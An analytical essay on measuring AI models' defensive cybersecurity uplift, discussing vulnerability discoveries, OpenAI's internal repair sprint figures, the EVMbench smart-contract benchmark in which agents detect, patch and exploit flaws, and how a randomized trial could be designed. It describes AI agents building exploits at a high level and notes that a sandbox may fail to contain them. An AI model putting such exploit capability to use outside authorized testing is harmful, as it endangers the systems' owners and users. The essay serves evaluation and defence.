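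PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, is a less clear case. OpenAI reported in October that the security company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it. But another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one, so PHP's maintainers would probably have learned about both without Calif's work, though perhaps later. Even a few weeks' warning could be valuable, because if two security companies can find the same flaw, attackers may be able to as well. OpenAI also helped coordinate the response, in which companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the flaws became public. That help could have been worthwhile regardless of who found the flaws.

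Codex can also be tested against independently discovered vulnerabilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it flagged patterns that matched four of six vulnerabilities that later received CVE numbers and fixes in dnsmasq, a small networking program. Unlike planted flaws, these six were real programming mistakes. But the sample is so small that, even if the six were typical, Codex could flag anywhere from about 30% to 90% of such flaws. It is also unclear how many harmless patterns Codex flagged in dnsmasq.

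### OpenAI's internal sprint

OpenAI's most detailed figures on repairs come from an internal "code red", a 250-person sprint on its own systems that covered more than 100 service areas. The company gives results for several stages of the work in *The defender's window is closing*.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First day | 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed |
| Merging reports | 37% of findings were duplicates |
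| Testing suspected flaws | 19.5% of findings reproduced; 0.81% false positives after testing |
| Finding the responsible team | 90.6% of assignments accepted |
| Repair | 0.53% of fixes reversed |

OpenAI's early severity ratings were too broad and changed with the instructions the agents received. Duplicates were so common that OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had improved the sorting. It also had to learn to distinguish flaws that couldn't be reproduced from tests that hadn't run properly.

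That last problem affects how to read the very low false-positive rate. Suppose the agents began with 1,000 findings. Removing duplicates would leave 630. If OpenAI tested all of these and reproduced 19.5%, it would have about 123 confirmed flaws, one of them false. It would also have 507 findings it hadn't reproduced, and if only a tenth of those were real, it would have set aside about 51 genuine flaws. The low rate means engineers can trust the findings that pass the test, but it doesn't show that the test catches most of the flaws that matter.

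OpenAI's *Defense Factory* includes a chart of repairs over five full weeks. According to its caption, the chart counts selected reports of urgent and high-priority findings that people or systems had marked as done or resolved, which does not prove that a fix was deployed and independently verified. OpenAI was cautious because it had found a gap between merged and deployed patches. It expanded its follow-up checks but kept automatic reopening of issues switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays, so an issue could remain marked as closed before its fix had taken effect.

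Even if every fix had worked, the sprint couldn't show how much the models had contributed. OpenAI told its staff that security took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Any company that put 250 people to work on its security problems would fix many of them, even without AI. Some of the 53 issues closed on the first day may already have been known, since the teams began with urgent problems while still gathering existing findings and mapping their systems.

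OpenAI could have learned more by introducing the new tools in stages. It could have given the models to a randomly chosen half of the service areas at the start, while the other half had the same number of people but only the usual tools for the first few weeks. It could then have compared how quickly each group got verified fixes running.

### EVMbench

In 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which measures attack and defense on the same set of flaws in smart contracts. These are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes a collection of 120 vulnerabilities from 40 projects on Code4rena, a platform where people compete to find flaws in such contracts.

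| Task | What the AI agent does | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reviews the code and writes a report | Another model checks how many of the known flaws the report includes |
| Patch | Changes the code to remove the flaws | The original tests must still pass, and the tests that exploit the flaws must fail |
| Exploit | Attacks the contract on a private copy of the Ethereum blockchain | The benchmark checks the result on the blockchain, such as whether money has moved |

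Smart contracts suit this kind of test because a successful attack is unmistakable. The patch task is also a good test of repair, since an agent can't pass by deleting the flawed code if the original tests depend on it. But the tests may not cover every way to exploit the flaw.

OpenAI and Paradigm tested eight models in 14 combinations of model and agent software. They concluded that the main bottleneck was finding flaws, not repairing or exploiting them. If that holds more widely, better discovery would help both attackers and defenders, because their agents could often write the exploit or the patch once they had found the flaw. This is consistent with OpenAI's June statement that defenders already had too many findings, because an overworked maintainer may have no time to act on a good report even when an AI agent could easily write the patch.

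The benchmark is less useful for measuring uplift because it tests agents working alone and doesn't compare people with and without them. The detection score counts the known flaws an agent finds but doesn't penalize false alarms. Those known flaws come from human reviews, so an agent gets no credit for finding flaws the reviewers missed, which is where it could add the most. Smart contracts are often difficult or impossible to change after launch, so success at patching them before launch is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital could repair a system already in use.

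### How to measure defensive uplift

A better study would match security teams by experience and the kind of software they maintain, then randomly assign the teams in each match to different tools. One group would keep its usual tools without AI, another would get a model with ordinary safeguards, and a third would get the same model with the reduced safeguards of a program such as Daybreak Blue. Comparing the first two groups would show what the model adds, and comparing the last two would show what special access adds, which matters for OpenAI's policy because the model with ordinary safeguards is already on sale.

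Each team would work on software with recent flaws that the model couldn't have read about in training. The main measure would be the time until a working fix was running on the affected machines. The researchers would also record missed flaws, hours spent on false alarms and any services that a patch broke. People who didn't know which tools a team had used would check the fixes. OpenAI recommends similar measures to other companies in its *Defense Factory playbook*, which suggests tracking whether deployed fixes "close exposures faster, without breaking services" and whether the work can grow without a matching rise in human effort.

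The study would also need authorized attackers, some with the model and some without, working on copies of the same software. Suppose that without the model, defenders take 20 days to deploy a fix and attackers take 10 days to build an exploit. With the model, defenders take 5 days and attackers take 1. The period in which an attacker has an exploit and the defender has no fix shrinks from 10 days to 4, even though attackers have become ten times as fast and defenders only four times. Whether people are safer also depends on how many more attackers can build the exploit with the model, so the study should include less skilled attackers.

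The number of teams the study needs depends on what it is meant to detect. The table gives rough numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The repair-time numbers assume that teams vary widely, with a fairly slow team taking about 2.7 times as long as a typical one. The intrusion numbers assume that 5% of organizations without the model suffer a serious intrusion each year.

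| Effect of the model | Teams or organizations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Repair time falls by half | 33 |
| Repair time falls by 20% | 315 |
| Yearly intrusions fall from 5% to 2.5% of organizations | 900 |
| Yearly intrusions fall from 5% to 4% of organizations | 6,700 |

A company as large as OpenAI could detect a big improvement in repair time on its own systems. It is much harder to show that a model prevents intrusions, the benefit that matters most. The 2,000 or so organizations and workspaces with Daybreak access in September 2026 would have been just enough to detect a halving of intrusions, if OpenAI could have given access to a random half of them.

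### Why such a study is difficult

New models come out faster than researchers can finish a long trial. OpenAI released three Codex models between November 2025 and February 2026, so a six-month study of the first would have ended after the other two came out. The results would still be useful if the researchers kept the same tasks and repeated the trial with each new model, but that would cost more.

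It is also hard to keep the control group away from AI, because most programmers can buy or download a capable model. A team told to work without AI may have to go back to methods it has abandoned. Teams will also know which group they are in, and those with a new tool may try harder.

The effects also spread beyond the teams in the study, which makes them harder to measure. If a team with the model fixes a flaw in a shared library, the control group benefits when it installs the update, and the measured difference shrinks. But publishing the fix may also help attackers target organizations that are slow to update. A study that followed only the participating teams would miss both effects.

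Companies rarely want outsiders to see their unfixed flaws. Many intrusions also go unnoticed, so a team with better monitoring might appear to suffer more of them. The attackers' side of the study would produce working exploits that researchers would have to contain, and the Hugging Face incident showed that an ordinary sandbox may not be enough.

Withholding a useful defense from some teams could also seem unfair, though less so when there isn't enough access or support for everyone. OpenAI already admits organizations to its programs in stages, and it could draw lots to decide which of several equally suitable applicants go first. Those still waiting would serve as the control group.

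### Comparisons from 2026 that come close

Yang and colleagues' October test of Codex Security compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the security plugin and found that the model detected fewer flaws with it. Few people would have guessed this from OpenAI's own totals of commits scanned and findings fixed, which include no such comparison. But the study tested only the plugin's effect on the model's ability to detect flaws. It did not measure how much a model helps a team, or what happens after a flaw is detected.

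Mozilla's experience with Anthropic's Mythos Preview comes closer to measuring an outcome. Mozilla's monthly number of security fixes rose fourteenfold, an increase too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. Because these were real repairs in a widely used product, the increase is probably the best evidence that a model can help a skilled team fix far more. However, this is a before-and-after comparison of one organization, and Mozilla also put much more effort into security during that period.

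OpenAI will soon have another chance to run a proper comparison. On 2 November, it announced that it was preparing its next internal sprint with Cathedral, an outside security company. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test fixes. Having outsiders check the fixes would address the warning on OpenAI's repair chart. To measure uplift, some teams would also have to start the sprint without the models.
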